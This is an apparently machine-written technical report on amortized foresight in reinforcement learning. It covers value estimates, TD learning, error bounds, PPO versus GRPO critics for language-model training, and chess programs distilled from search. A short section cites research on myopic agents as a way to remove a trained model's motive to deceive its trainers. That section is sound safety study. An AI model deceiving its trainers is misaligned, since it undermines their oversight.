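# Amortized foresight: learned values, policies and habits in place of modelling the far future

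## Acting for the distant future without simulating it

Amortized foresight means acting well for distant outcomes by using values, policies or habits learned earlier, with little or no simulation at the moment of choice. In explicit search, by contrast, an agent generates possible futures when it has to choose, scores them, and picks the action that leads to the best one. The idea of amortized foresight draws on statistics, the psychology of habit and reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards. Since 2022, researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people intend, have also used the idea to argue about what kind of agent training produces.

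Suppose two software agents each end an afternoon's work by copying a file to a second disk. The first uses a model of how disks age to simulate the coming months. It finds some futures in which the main disk fails, compares how those futures go with and without a copy, and makes the copy. The second copies the file because it always does so at the end of a session. It never represents a disk failure. Someone who watched only that afternoon could not tell the agents apart, and if the main disk fails in March, both owners get their work back.

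Disk failures still help to explain why the second agent makes copies. Sessions that ended with a copy may have turned out better in its training, or it may have learned from people who began making copies after losing files. Either way, the foresight was exercised earlier, possibly by someone else, and the agent now responds to a cue.

### Rewards, horizons and search

In reinforcement learning, the agent is whatever makes the choices, and the environment is everything the agent cannot change at will. At each time step, the agent takes an action, and the environment moves to a new state and returns a reward, which is a single number. A policy is a rule that maps each state to an action, or to probabilities over actions. It can be anything from a lookup table to a program that calculates for an hour before each move.

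The agent's aim is to collect as much reward as it can over the long run, with later rewards usually counting for less. The discount factor, written γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. The quantity to maximise is therefore

$$G = R_1 + \gamma R_2 + \gamma^2 R_3 + \dots$$

If the reward is 1 at every step forever, this sum is 1/(1−γ), which serves as a rough effective horizon of 10 steps at γ = 0.9 and 100 steps at γ = 0.99. The weight fades gradually, so at γ = 0.99 a reward 100 steps away keeps about 37% of its weight, and one 500 steps away keeps less than 1%.

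An agent's horizon is measured in steps, so how far ahead it looks in real time depends on how long a step is. Suppose that one step is one working day, that making a backup reduces reward by 1, and that there is a 1% chance of a disk failure 90 working days from now that would reduce reward by 1,000 without a backup. At γ = 0.99, the expected loss, discounted to today, is about 4, so the backup is worth making. At γ = 0.9, it is below 0.001, so the backup is not worth making. If one step is instead a minute of work, 90 eight-hour days contain 43,200 steps, and even the agent with γ = 0.99 has no reason to make the backup.

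To calculate such figures when it chooses an action, the first agent needs a world model, meaning anything that predicts the next state from a state and an action. Chaining these predictions produces a rollout, a simulated sequence of future states and actions. Explicit search generates many rollouts, adds up the discounted reward along each, and takes the first action of the best one. The number of possible sequences grows too quickly to simulate them all. With ten actions available at every step, there are ten billion sequences of ten steps and 10^100 sequences of a hundred steps. Practical search programs prune most of the tree, cut the remaining branches short, and estimate how good the state at the end of each branch is.

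### Paying for the answer in advance

Amortizing a cost means spreading it out. Amos (2022), in *Tutorial on amortized optimization*, gives the general form of the computational version. It involves a family of related problems, one for each context x, where the goal is to find the y that minimises an objective f(y; x). A conventional solver searches for the best y for one x and usually starts over for the next. An amortized method trains a model on many contexts to predict the solution directly from x.

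For an agent, the context is the state s and the solution is an action a. The cost is minus Q(s, a), where Q(s, a) is the total discounted reward to expect after taking action a in state s. Solving the problem afresh in each state means computing

$$a(s) = \arg\max_a \, Q(s, a)$$

every time a state comes up. Amortizing it means choosing, once, the adjustable numbers θ inside a policy network π:

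$$\hat\theta = \arg\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{s \sim p}\left[\, Q(s, \pi_\theta(s)) \,\right]$$

After that, the agent only has to evaluate the network on its current state. Both lines contain an argmax, which finds the highest-scoring option. The first searches over actions for the current state while the agent waits. The second searches over possible networks during training, and the score is an average over the training states s, which have distribution p. If solved problems are already available, another way to train is to adjust θ until the network's outputs match the known solutions as closely as possible.

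Q in the first line could come from rollouts, in which case the agent is doing explicit search. Q could also be a learned value estimate. Most of the foresight is then already in the estimate, and the agent only has to compare a few numbers.

Amortization can save a great deal of computing time. Amos's example is a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses images into a short code and reconstructs them, here trained on handwritten digits. For each image, the optimization problem is to find the code distribution that fits it best. Solving a batch of 1,024 of these problems from scratch took about 8 seconds. The amortized network produced solutions of the same quality in 0.4 milliseconds. Amos reports a 25,000-fold speed-up, although the rounded times give 20,000. Training the network also takes time, but with 8 seconds saved per batch, an hour of training would be recovered after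 450 batches.

An amortized network has to serve every state, so its answer in any one state may be worse than an answer worked out for that state alone. *Iterative Amortized Policy Optimization* (2020) calls this shortfall an amortization gap and illustrates it with a policy network whose one-shot output misses the best available action. A network gets closer if it receives feedback on the direction in which the objective improves and then revises its first guess. Amos calls a model fully amortized if it never uses the objective after training, and semi-amortized if it keeps using the objective to refine its answer. The second backup agent is fully amortized, and it would keep copying files after the copies had stopped being useful.

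According to Amos, full amortization works best when solutions vary predictably with the context and the range of contexts is not too wide. That fits the second formula, which averages the quality of answers over p and gives no weight to states outside it.

### From inference to agents

The term comes from statistics, where researchers used it for inference, which means working out probable hidden causes from observations. Gershman and Goodman (2014), in *Amortized Inference in Probabilistic Reasoning*, pointed out that standard inference algorithms are "memoryless", so answering the same question twice takes as much computation as answering two different questions. People do not seem to work like that. Their example is a picture of a dalmatian that most viewers struggle to make out at first but recognise instantly afterwards.

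They tested the idea with a puzzle about military officers whom an enemy is trying to bribe. An officer defects with probability 0.7 if the superior officer defects and 0.3 if the superior stays loyal, and subjects had to guess who had defected from partial information. One of the harder questions contained an easier one as a component. Among the 73 people who saw the easier question first, their answers to it helped predict their answers to the harder one (a correlation of 0.28). This was not the case for the 73 who saw the questions in the opposite order. In a second experiment, people also answered the harder question faster, relative to a comparable baseline question, when they had already done the easier one. A correlation of 0.28 is weak, and the task was short and artificial, but the pattern is what we would expect if people reused their first answer, including any errors in it, to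 work out the second.

Choosing actions can be treated as a form of inference. Statisticians often do inference by optimization, searching a family of probability distributions for the one that fits best, and the same approach can be used to infer which actions are likely given that things go well. In *Reinforcement Learning as Iterative and Amortised Inference*, Millidge, Seth and colleagues (2020) used this idea to classify reinforcement learning algorithms by whether they solve each state separately ("iterative") or learn one function for all states ("amortised"), and by whether they produce a single-step policy or a plan, meaning a whole sequence of actions. Planning algorithms are iterative plans, the standard methods that learn without a world model are amortised policies, and some techniques from control theory are iterative policies. No established algorithm fit the remaining category,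 amortised plans, which are functions that output a whole sequence of actions in response to a state. Millidge and colleagues compared these to the fixed action patterns of animals, innate sequences of behaviour that a stimulus sets off. They also suggested combining the approaches, keeping planning, which takes more computation, for states where the learned answer is known to be poor.

Beren Millidge, the first author of that paper, applied the distinction to AI alignment in 2022, first in a blog post and then in a revised version, *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimisation*, written at the AI safety company Conjecture. "Direct" optimization there means computing the best response on the spot, and explicit search is the kind relevant to foresight. Millidge complained that much alignment writing pictured future AI as a direct optimizer of unlimited power, when nearly all of machine learning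 was amortized. A policy trained without a world model uses reward only as a source of updates during training. Once trained, it repeats and generalizes what earned reward before, which Millidge thought probably made such agents safer.

A commenter under the post gave an example from language models. Suppose developers have a reward model, a network that scores responses by how much people would like them. They can generate many responses to each question, score them all and keep the best, which is direct optimization. Or they can use the same scores to train the language model until a single response is usually good, which is amortized optimization. Both methods aim for high scores, but the second does most of the work during training instead of each time a question is asked.

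A reply in the same discussion gave another reason not to simulate the far future, besides the computation required. Small errors in a model, or in the execution of a plan, grow quickly, until the prediction is almost no help in telling which outcome to expect. Practical controllers deal with this by checking what actually happened and planning again at every step. An agent that wants to protect a file for months therefore gains little from simulating those months in detail.

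Millidge expected advanced systems to be mostly amortized with some search on top, much as people seem to act from habit in familiar tasks and deliberate when a problem is new and important. Millidge also argued that, given unlimited computing power, a direct optimizer finds the best solution, while an amortized one converges only on the best summary of the solutions in its data. Another commenter objected that developers tend to spend extra computing power on generating more experience for the agent, in which case the data may come to include whatever a search would have found. This is a good objection, because the contrast assumes a fixed dataset, which reinforcement learning rarely has, so the line between the two kinds of optimizer can shift.

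### Two kinds of short-sightedness

An agent has myopic preferences if it cares only about near outcomes. It has myopic cognition if it does not model distant outcomes when choosing, whatever it cares about. Agents often have one without the other.

Mark Xu and Evan Hubinger describe a good test case in *Open Problems in Myopia*. They are interested in agents with strictly myopic preferences (γ = 0), because an agent that never gives up reward now for reward later seems to have no motive for deceiving its trainers. Their toy environment has one button. Pressing it gives a reward of 1 in the current episode and −10 in the next, so an agent that cares only about the current episode should press it every time.

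An agent that cares only about the present episode may still refrain from pressing if it reasons that its predecessor in the last episode was the same sort of agent and decided in the same way. If it presses, its predecessor presumably pressed too, and its total is 1 − 10 = −9. If it refrains, so did its predecessor, and its total is 0. Xu and Hubinger get a similar result from an agent that doesn't know which time step it is at. Suppose pressing imposes a penalty of 10 on every agent after step 1,000. An agent that puts more than a 10% chance on being past that step expects to lose more by pressing than it gains. In both cases the agent has near-sighted preferences but reasons about distant episodes, so its behaviour looks patient.

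The second backup agent has the reverse combination.

| | Models distant outcomes when choosing | Does not model them (myopic cognition) |
|---|---|---|
| **Distant outcomes count** | The agent that simulates a disk failure and then makes a copy | The agent that makes a copy whenever a session ends |
| **Only near outcomes count (myopic preferences)** | The button agent that reasons about its predecessor and refrains | A button agent that has learned that pressing pays 1, and presses |

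Xu and Hubinger use "myopic cognition" more broadly, to mean whatever in the way a trained agent chooses would make it reliably press the button, and they admit that it is unclear exactly what that is. They distinguish it from myopic training. Rewarding a system only for immediate results may produce an agent that chooses myopically, but does not guarantee it. Training that takes account of results months away can also produce an agent that never thinks about them, as with the habit of making backups.

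Xu and Hubinger note that every sequence of actions fits some myopic goal. The second backup agent, for example, might simply like copying files at closing time. For this agent, "distant outcomes count" in the table means that, in the process that shaped it, losing a file months later affected what it learned. That can be true whether or not anything inside the agent amounts to caring about the file.

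From here on, this report covers the top right cell, where effects are long-range and thinking is short-range. The first question is how distant the outcomes can be, how hard the task, and how unfamiliar the situation before an agent has to start simulating. The second is whether amortization removes far-sighted reasoning or conceals it. A network trained to reproduce a search's answers might do so by recognising patterns, or it might come to run something like a search internally, with no visible rollouts to inspect. Millidge thought the networks of 2022 were poorly suited to internal search because they had a fixed number of layers and no way to branch, but was openly unsure. One commenter replied that nobody knows what kind of architecture a search requires.

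## Learned value estimates

Take a version of the backup problem with round figures, faced by an agent that has a value estimate for each option. At the end of a session, the agent can make a copy, which costs 1, or skip it. If it skips, nothing happens for 100 steps. Then the disk fails with probability 0.5, and the owner loses an unsaved file worth 20. With γ = 0.99,

$$Q(\text{skip}) = -0.5 \times 20 \times 0.99^{100} \approx -3.66, \qquad Q(\text{back up}) = -1$$

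The agent makes the copy because −1 is the larger number. All the work went into finding the −3.66.

### How a distant loss reaches the estimate

The discounted reward from now on equals the next reward plus γ times the discounted reward from the next state on. The value of a state under a policy π therefore satisfies the Bellman equation:

$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, R + \gamma V^\pi(s') \,\right]$$

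R is the next reward, s′ is the next state, and the average is over everything that might happen while the agent follows π. In the example, the state just before the possible failure has a value of −10. One step earlier the value is 0.99 × −10 = −9.9, two steps earlier it is −9.8, and 100 steps earlier it is −3.66. An agent with a world model could calculate these values without ever losing a file.

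Temporal-difference (TD) learning estimates the same values from experience, with no world model. After every step, its simplest version, TD(0), adjusts the estimate for the state the agent has just left:

$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha\left[\, R + \gamma V(s') - V(s) \,\right]$$

The step size α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the estimate moves. The bracket is the TD error, the gap between the old estimate and the target, a better-informed estimate made a step later. Researchers call this bootstrapping because the target includes another estimate, V(s′). *Temporal-Difference Learning*, a textbook chapter, gives the example of a commuter who expects a 30-minute drive, is still in a traffic jam after 25 minutes, and now expects 25 more. The commuter can already raise the original estimate towards 50 minutes. A Monte Carlo method, which learns only from complete outcomes, would have to wait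 until the drive was over.

Bootstrapping is slow when the outcome is many steps away. Suppose the agent keeps a separate estimate for every state (the "tabular" case), starts them all at 0, and uses α = 1, so that each update replaces the old estimate. The first time a skipped backup ends in a lost file, the 100 updates before the loss each compare 0 with 0 and change nothing. Only the estimate for the last state changes. In the next episode, the estimate for the state before it changes too, because its successor now has a nonzero estimate. The loss moves back one state per episode, so Q(skip) first changes in the 101st episode. Until then the agent's estimate for skipping includes no loss, so it keeps skipping and loses about 50 files.

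With α = 1, each estimate also rests on a single outcome, which isn't enough to estimate a probability. Smaller step sizes average over many episodes but slow the process down. At α = 0.1, the agent needs about 950 episodes before its average estimate for skipping falls below −1. *RUDDER* (2018) points out that if α instead shrinks as 1/n, so that every estimate is the plain average of its past targets, the number of updates grows exponentially with the delay. For a delay of 100 steps, the agent needs more than 10^40 episodes.

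Monte Carlo learning does far better here. At the end of each episode, it moves the estimate for each step towards the outcome that followed. With α = 0.1, it takes about four episodes on average to push Q(skip) below −1. Its estimates are noisy, though, because the outcome also depends on everything else that happened along the way. Eligibility traces are a compromise. They pass part of each TD error straight back to earlier states, and that share is multiplied by γλ for each step back, where λ is a setting between 0 and 1. With λ = 0.9, about a hundred-thousandth of the error reaches a state 100 steps earlier.

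Bootstrapping is more useful when different paths lead to the same state. A commuter who moves to a new office but drives home on the same highway can keep every estimate from the highway onwards and only has to learn the first stretch. Similarly, an agent that already has a good estimate for "working without a backup" can value a new route into that state after a single step. The difficulty therefore depends more on how many links the agent still has to learn than on the length of the delay.

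### When the disk improves

Now suppose the owner installs a better disk that lowers the probability of failure from 0.5 to 0.05. Skipping is now worth −0.05 × 20 × 0.99^100 ≈ −0.37, so the agent should stop making copies. Once an agent that plans with a world model learns about the new disk, from the owner or from its own observations, it can change one number in the model, redo the calculation, and skip the backup that same afternoon.

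The other agent still has −3.66 in its table. Telling it about the disk doesn't change this value, because no entry in the table is about disks. It can relearn the value only by skipping backups, which it never does because −3.66 is lower than −1. If it explored by skipping at random once in every 20 sessions, it would need roughly 22,000 sessions at α = 0.1 to come to prefer skipping.

If a disk instead gets worse, an agent with a stored −0.37 keeps skipping, loses files, and so gathers the experience that will correct its estimate. Caution that has become unnecessary tends to last longer, because avoiding a risk produces no evidence about it. In this example, the excess caution loses only about 0.63 per session.

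### Why one step can be enough

A stored value can be as good as any amount of planning, provided it is exactly right. Let V*(s) be the most discounted reward that any policy can collect from state s. These optimal values satisfy their own Bellman equation, with a choice of action in it:

$$V^*(s) = \max_a \, \mathbb{E}\left[\, R + \gamma V^*(s') \,\right]$$

An agent that looks one step ahead scores each action by the quantity in brackets. To look two steps ahead, it would replace V*(s′) with the best score available from s′, which equals V*(s′) by the equation. The same is true at every further step, so a search of any depth gives each first action the same score as a search of depth one.

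This shows that deeper search adds nothing, but it doesn't show that the resulting policy is the best possible. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) proves that for a finite set of states. Any other policy, even one that acts at random or remembers its entire history, has an average score at the first step that can't exceed the maximum, so it can't beat V* at that step. Repeating the argument for n steps leaves a remainder of γ^n times a value, which goes to zero as n grows, so the policy collects at most V* in total. For the policy that always picks the action with the maximum score, each of these inequalities is an equality, so it collects exactly V*.

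The result holds only if the state includes everything that affects the future, such as the disk's age if age affects failure. Choosing actions with V also requires a one-step world model, because the agent must know where each action leads, whereas an agent with Q values needs no model.

### How much an error costs

Suppose that every estimate is within ε of the true V*. Singh and Yee (1994), in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*, tighten an earlier result by Dimitri Bertsekas and prove that an agent choosing one step ahead loses at most

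$$\frac{2\gamma\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

compared with an optimal agent. The agent prefers a worse action when its estimates flatter the state that action leads to, by up to ε, and undervalue the state the better action leads to, again by up to ε. One choice can therefore cost up to 2γε. The same can happen at every later step, and the discounted sum of those losses is the bound. For Q values the corresponding limit is 2ε/(1−γ).

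With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the bound on the loss is 1.98, which is 198 times the error and nearly twice the penalty for a backup. An agent would lose that much only if the errors worked against it in every state. Errors this small can't change the choice between −1 and −3.66, because the two estimates would have to be wrong by a combined 2.66 to reverse their order. Small errors matter when an agent faces many close decisions and the estimates are wrong in the same direction each time.

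Measuring ε directly requires knowing V*, but an agent can measure how much one more Bellman update would change its estimates. Singh and Yee note that if the largest change is δ, ε is at most δ/(1−γ). With γ = 0.99, even a δ of 0.01 allows an ε of 1 and a loss of 198. Estimates that closely agree with those for neighbouring states can still be far from the true values, because small discrepancies add up along a long chain of states.

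Errors also limit how far ahead a value estimate is useful. At γ = 0.99, an expected loss of 10 is discounted to 0.01 if it is about 687 steps away, and beyond that an error of 0.01 can hide it completely. Raising γ to 0.999 extends the range to about 6,900 steps, but it also raises the bound on the loss such an error can cause from 1.98 to 19.98, so an agent that gives more weight to the future needs more accurate estimates.

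Some explicit search can make up for poor ones. Suppose the agent simulates h steps with a world model and uses its value estimates only for the states at the end, as chess programs do when a value network scores the positions where a search stops. *Learning Off-Policy with Online Planning* (2020) gives a bound for this case, and *TD-M(PC)²* (2025) restates it. If the model and the search are exact, it reduces to

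$$\frac{2\gamma^h\varepsilon}{1-\gamma^h}$$

Both the discounting of the end state and the smaller number of times the agent consults its estimates help here. The smaller number assumes that the agent carries out all h steps before planning again. If it makes a new plan at every step, it consults the estimates every time, and Singh and Yee's argument gives the weaker limit 2γ^h ε/(1−γ). For γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the limits are:

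| Steps simulated (h) | Carries out the whole plan | Plans again at every step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.98 | 1.98 |
| 10 | 0.19 | 1.81 |
| 100 | 0.012 | 0.73 |

*Online Planning with Lookahead Policies* (2019) bounds the loss from planning h steps ahead in tasks with a fixed length of H steps and no discounting. The loss is at most 2(H/h)ε, where ε is the error in each value update. In a 100-step task, looking ten steps ahead instead of one cuts the limit from 200ε to 20ε.

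These figures assume a perfect world model. The bound in *TD-M(PC)²* has another term for a model whose predicted probabilities are off by up to ε_m. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, and values therefore between 0 and 100, this term is 2γε_m/(1−γ)² at every search depth, or 19.8 for ε_m = 0.001. Looking further ahead reduces the harm from bad value estimates but not the harm from a bad model. An agent with Q values doesn't use a model when it chooses, so this term doesn't apply to it, and if its Q values are off by at most 0.01, its loss is at most 2. These worst-case bounds don't show which method does better in practice, but search clearly isn't a safe default when the model may be inaccurate.

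None of this guarantees that learning will produce a small ε. Singh and Yee wrote in 1994 that few such guarantees existed for estimates stored in anything other than a table, and that researchers were finding it hard to get good ones.

### What a single number leaves out

A value estimate of −3.66 could represent an even chance of losing 20 100 steps from now, a certain loss of 10 at that time, a 1 in 2,000 chance of losing 20,000 at that time, or a certain loss of 3.66 right now. An owner might want to insure against only the 1 in 2,000 chance, but can't tell from the estimate which of these applies. The estimate also doesn't include whether the danger is a worn-out disk, a thief or a careless colleague, so news of a better disk can't change it.

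Dayan (1993), in *Improving Generalization for Temporal Difference Learning*, introduced a way to keep more of this information. The successor representation stores, for each state s, how much time the agent can expect to spend in every other state, with later visits counting for less:

$$M(s, s') = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \, \mathbf{1}(s_t = s')\right], \qquad V(s) = \sum_{s'} M(s, s')\, r(s')$$

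The symbol **1** equals 1 when the agent is in s′ at time t and 0 otherwise, and r(s′) is the expected reward there. The value of a state is now a sum over the states it leads to, each weighted by its reward. An agent can learn M by the same TD method as V, treating visits to s′ as rewards, so information travels back to earlier states just as slowly.

For an agent that skips the backup, the entry in M for "disk failed, file unsaved" is 0.5 × 0.99^100 ≈ 0.183, and multiplying by −20 gives −3.66 again. Suppose the owner now says the file is worth only 2. The agent changes one reward from −20 to −2, gets −0.37, and skips the backup at once. *Reward Bases*, a paper on how brains might handle several kinds of reward, describes this instant revaluation as the main attraction of storing M.

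If the file is still worth 20 but the failure probability drops to 0.05, the correct value is again −0.37. This time the error is in the 0.183, which combines the disk's reliability with 100 steps of discounting and which the agent has to relearn from experience. M also depends on the policy that produced it, so it becomes outdated when the agent changes its later choices. The successor representation is therefore intermediate between a value estimate and a world model, because it adapts immediately to new rewards but not to new dynamics.

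Psychologists can test people for the same pattern. *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* describes a task in which participants learn two sequences of three images, each ending in a different reward. They then see only the later parts of the sequences, with either the rewards or the final images swapped, and choose between the two starting images. Someone who relies on a successor representation should cope with swapped rewards but not with swapped images. *Rigid reduced successor representation as a potential mechanism for addiction* reports that Momennejad and colleagues found people have particular trouble with changed transitions. How people learn such a representation is less clear. *Trial-by-trial learning of successor representations in human behavior* (Kahn, Bassett and Daw, 2025) points out that researchers had often assumed TD(0) without comparing it with alternatives such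 as eligibility traces.

### Value estimates in language-model training

When developers train a language model by reinforcement learning, the state is the text so far, each action is the next token (a word or part of a word), and the reward usually comes at the end, for instance when the model's code passes its tests. To reinforce the right actions, the training method needs to measure how much better the result was than expected.

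Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) trains a second network, the critic, to estimate V for each partial text. It then scores an action by its advantage, which in its k-step form is

$$\hat A_t^{(k)} = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \dots + \gamma^{k-1} r_{t+k-1} + \gamma^k V(s_{t+k}) - V(s_t)$$

With k = 1, this is the TD error. If k runs to the end of the task, the later estimate drops out, and the critic only supplies a baseline, V(s_t), to subtract from the real outcome. In practice, PPO mixes the estimates for all values of k, and a setting λ controls how much the mixture relies on the critic.

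Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) has no critic. It generates a group of responses to the same prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, and usually divides by the standard deviation. Suppose that in four runs of the backup task, without discounting, two make the copy (−1 each), one skips it and loses the file (−20), and one skips it and keeps the file (0). The average is −5.5, so before the division each backup gets a credit of 4.5, the skip that lost the file gets −14.5, and the skip that kept it gets 5.5, more than either backup. It takes an average over many runs to see that skipping is the worse choice. Every token in a run also gets the same credit, whether or not it affected the result.

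Early work on training language models from human feedback mostly used PPO. Most open-source developers gave up critics after DeepSeek got strong reasoning results with GRPO in its R1 model, according to *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026). *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the usual complaints: a separate critic doubles memory use, needs many samples to train, and is often wrong because the final reward is very hard to predict from an unfinished response.

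Longer tasks have led some developers to use critics again. *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes a coding model whose developers chose PPO partly so that they could penalise a single bad tool call without penalising the rest of the run. *T1* (2026) describes an agent that works in a computer terminal, which its developers first trained with GRPO. The model solved 46 of 89 test tasks after 10 training steps and 46 again after 20, so they switched to PPO. They noted that GRPO learns nothing from a group in which every run fails, and that repeating long tasks to fill the groups leaves less of the budget for new ones. Twenty steps is a short trial, so the result by itself is weak evidence.

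Wei and colleagues offer much better evidence, from more than 1,200 training runs that compared PPO and GRPO at different batch sizes (the number of episodes behind each update). PPO generally won with small batches, and GRPO caught up as the batches grew. On longer tasks, GRPO needed larger batches to catch up. In a simulated pendulum task, it overtook a version of PPO that relied heavily on its critic at a batch size of 4 when episodes lasted 5 steps, at 256 when they lasted 25, and at 65,536 when they lasted 200. With language models working in a terminal, PPO led by up to 5.9 percentage points at the smaller batch sizes, and the methods tied at 2,048. PPO also matched one GRPO result with about a quarter of the computing time (91 GPU-hours against 342), though at the largest batch size GRPO reached the same performance as PPO with 18–29% less computing time.

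A critic therefore seems to help most when tasks are long and experience is scarce, but its estimates are also worst under those conditions. In *From Outcomes to Steps*, Liu, Kai and colleagues (2026) stopped language agents partway through household and shopping tasks, sampled several possible next actions, and ran each one to the end several times to see which did best. They then checked whether the critic ranked pairs of actions correctly. Far from the end of the task, it did little better than chance, though it could still predict returns to some extent. The bounds above help explain this result. When one action out of dozens changes the final result only slightly, a modest error in V is enough to hide the difference.

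These findings are compatible because a critic can be useful as a baseline without ranking actions correctly. It only has to remove some of the noise caused by differences in task difficulty. In the pendulum task and a simulated running task, Wei and colleagues also tried PPO with the critic only as a baseline, so that no later estimate entered the advantage. At every batch size, this version scored within 0.004 of the one that relied lightly on the critic. The critics also learned from complete outcomes instead of bootstrapping, so a failure at the end of a task immediately affected every earlier estimate. TD(0)'s step-by-step passing of estimates was responsible for little of the long-range learning in these experiments.

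Several groups are trying to make the value estimates more reliable. Liu and colleagues train the critic to predict the probability that the task will succeed. They credit an action when that probability rises, and give this signal less weight when the critic's predictions have been poor. This improved success rates by up to 4.1 percentage points. *FOCUS* (2026) describes a method that samples several continuations from the intermediate states where more data should most improve the critic. On a test of difficult web research, the method beat the best alternative by 7.2 points with the same generation budget for each training step. Both results suggest that better long-range estimates are useful, although *FOCUS* uses extra rollouts during training to get them.

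As *TPPO* (2026) explains, a critic estimates the chance of success under the policy that generated its training data, so every improvement to the policy also makes the critic's estimates slightly out of date. This is the same problem as with the new disk, except that here the agent changes.

In all of these methods, developers use the critic to train the model and don't need it afterwards. Wei and colleagues even gave their critics the reference answers or the grading tests, which no one would have in ordinary use. The foresight is compressed twice, first into the critic's estimates and then into the policy trained with them. It covers only outcomes that affect the reward. The longest tasks in Wei and colleagues' experiments allowed 64 turns before the tests ran and the episode ended. If a model's code passes the tests but causes a failure three months later, that failure has no effect on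 the estimates unless someone builds it into the reward.

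## Policies trained to copy a search, tested in chess

If an agent's value estimates were exactly right, searching deeper would never improve its choices. The strength a program gains by searching therefore shows how far its learned estimates fall short. Chess is a good place to measure this because the only reward comes at the end of a game that often lasts 100 moves, counting both players' moves, and strong search programs can act as teachers.

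### AlphaZero's training loop

In 2017, researchers at DeepMind introduced AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games. Its network takes in a position and produces two outputs. One is a policy prior, the probability it gives to each legal move before any further deliberation. The other is a value estimate, which predicts the result of the game. Braun (2026), in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, describes the loop that improves both:

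1. The program simulates a line of play from the current position. At each position s, it follows the move a with the highest value of

$$Q(s,a) + c\,\pi_0(a \mid s)\,\frac{\sqrt{N(s)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

Q is the average result found so far after that move, π₀ is the policy prior, N counts visits, and c sets how much the search explores. A move scores highly if it has gone well so far, or if it has a high prior and few visits.
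2. When the line reaches a position new to the search, the network estimates its value, and the program updates Q for every move that led there.
3. After several hundred simulations, the program plays a move, usually the one with the most visits.
4. After the game, training shifts the policy prior towards the share of visits each move received, and the value estimates towards the actual result.
5. The improved network guides the searches in the next games.

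This kind of search is called Monte Carlo tree search. Suppose the policy prior favours a move that wins a pawn, but the search finds that the opponent has a dangerous reply. Q for that move falls, and the search visits a safer move more often. After training on many such positions, the network gives the safer move a higher probability before any search.

Braun trained a small network in this way for 2.5 days on a machine rented for $43.20. The network learned from 3.25 million games and roughly 100 billion simulations. Braun then measured its strength in Elo, the usual chess rating. A player rated 100 points above an opponent can expect to score 64%, counting a draw as half a win, and a player rated 400 points above can expect 91%. Ratings are relative to a pool of opponents, so ratings from different studies aren't exactly comparable.

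| Simulations per move | Rating |
|---|---|
| None (policy only) | 1,658 |
| 100 | 2,456 |
| 1,000 | 2,925 |
| 10,000 | 3,114 |
| 100,000 | 3,251 |

During training, the searches used 300 to 600 simulations per move. A policy that perfectly copied the last of these searches would be rated between 2,456 and 2,925, but the actual policy is rated about 800 points below the lower figure. Although the network had learned from 100 billion simulations, running 100 more when choosing a move still made its play much stronger.

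### How much the prior counts

The policy prior affects how an agent uses what its search finds. Suppose the agent wants a high Q but pays a penalty for departing from its prior. It then chooses the policy π that maximises

$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,Q(a) \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, and β sets the size of the penalty. The solution is

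$$\pi(a) \propto \pi_0(a)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{Q(a)}{\beta}\right)$$

where ∝ means that the agent rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

Suppose the prior gives 0.9 to skipping a backup and 0.1 to making one, the Q values are 0 for skipping and 1 for making it, and β = 0.5. The weights are then 0.9 and 0.1 × e² ≈ 0.74, so the agent makes the backup only 45% of the time, although that is clearly the better action. If the prior for the backup were 0.001, the agent would make it 0.7% of the time. With the original prior of 0.1, lowering β to 0.1 would raise the rate from 45% to more than 99.9%.

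*Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization* (Grill and colleagues, 2020) shows that AlphaZero's visit counts approximately solve a version of this problem with the two distributions in the KL term swapped. The solution is π(a) = βπ₀(a)/(α − Q(a)), where α makes the probabilities add up to 1. In the backup example, this gives 59% instead of 45%.

In AlphaZero, β also shrinks as the search goes on, roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of simulations. With c = 1.5 and 30 legal moves, it is about 0.115 after 100 simulations and 0.015 after 10,000. Suppose a move with a prior of 0.1 has a value just 0.1 higher than a rival with a prior of 0.9. The formula gives it about 27% of the visits in the shorter search and 87% in the longer one, so in a long search a fairly small difference in value can outweigh the prior. In a short search, a good move with a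 very low prior may get no visits, and then the training data contain no evidence that the move was good.

The prior can also come from people. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, started from networks that other researchers had trained only to predict human moves. The strongest of these chess networks, which copied players rated 1900 to 1999, played hundreds of rating points below those players except in very fast games, where people have little time to calculate. Adding a search of 50 simulations made it much stronger and raised its accuracy in predicting those players' moves from 53.2% to 54.3%. Prediction improved more for stronger players, as we would expect if they calculate more and a network that copies their moves picks up only part of that calculation.

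### Learning from Stockfish

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) measured how much of a search a network can learn to copy. They took 10 million human games from the chess site Lichess and had Stockfish 16, the strongest search-based chess engine at the time, evaluate every legal move in every position for 50 milliseconds each. This took about 8,864 days of computing time and produced 15.3 billion estimates of the chance of winning after a move. They then trained transformers, the type of network behind language models, with up to 270 million parameters.

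They compared three things a network could learn to predict:

- **Action values:** the chance of winning after each legal move. The program plays the move with the highest value.
- **State values:** the chance of winning from a position. The program tries each legal move and picks the one that leaves the opponent worst off.
- **Stockfish's best move:** the program plays whichever move the network considers most likely. Researchers call this behavioural cloning.

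In tests with a smaller network, the version trained on action values solved 83.3% of a set of chess puzzles, compared with 77.5% for state values and 65.7% for cloning the best move. Action values had an advantage because each position supplies about 30 of them, but only one state value or best move. When Ruoss and colleagues gave each version the same number of data points, the two value-based versions tied, and cloning was still about 250 Elo points behind. Much of that difference may be because a best-move label doesn't include how bad the other moves are.

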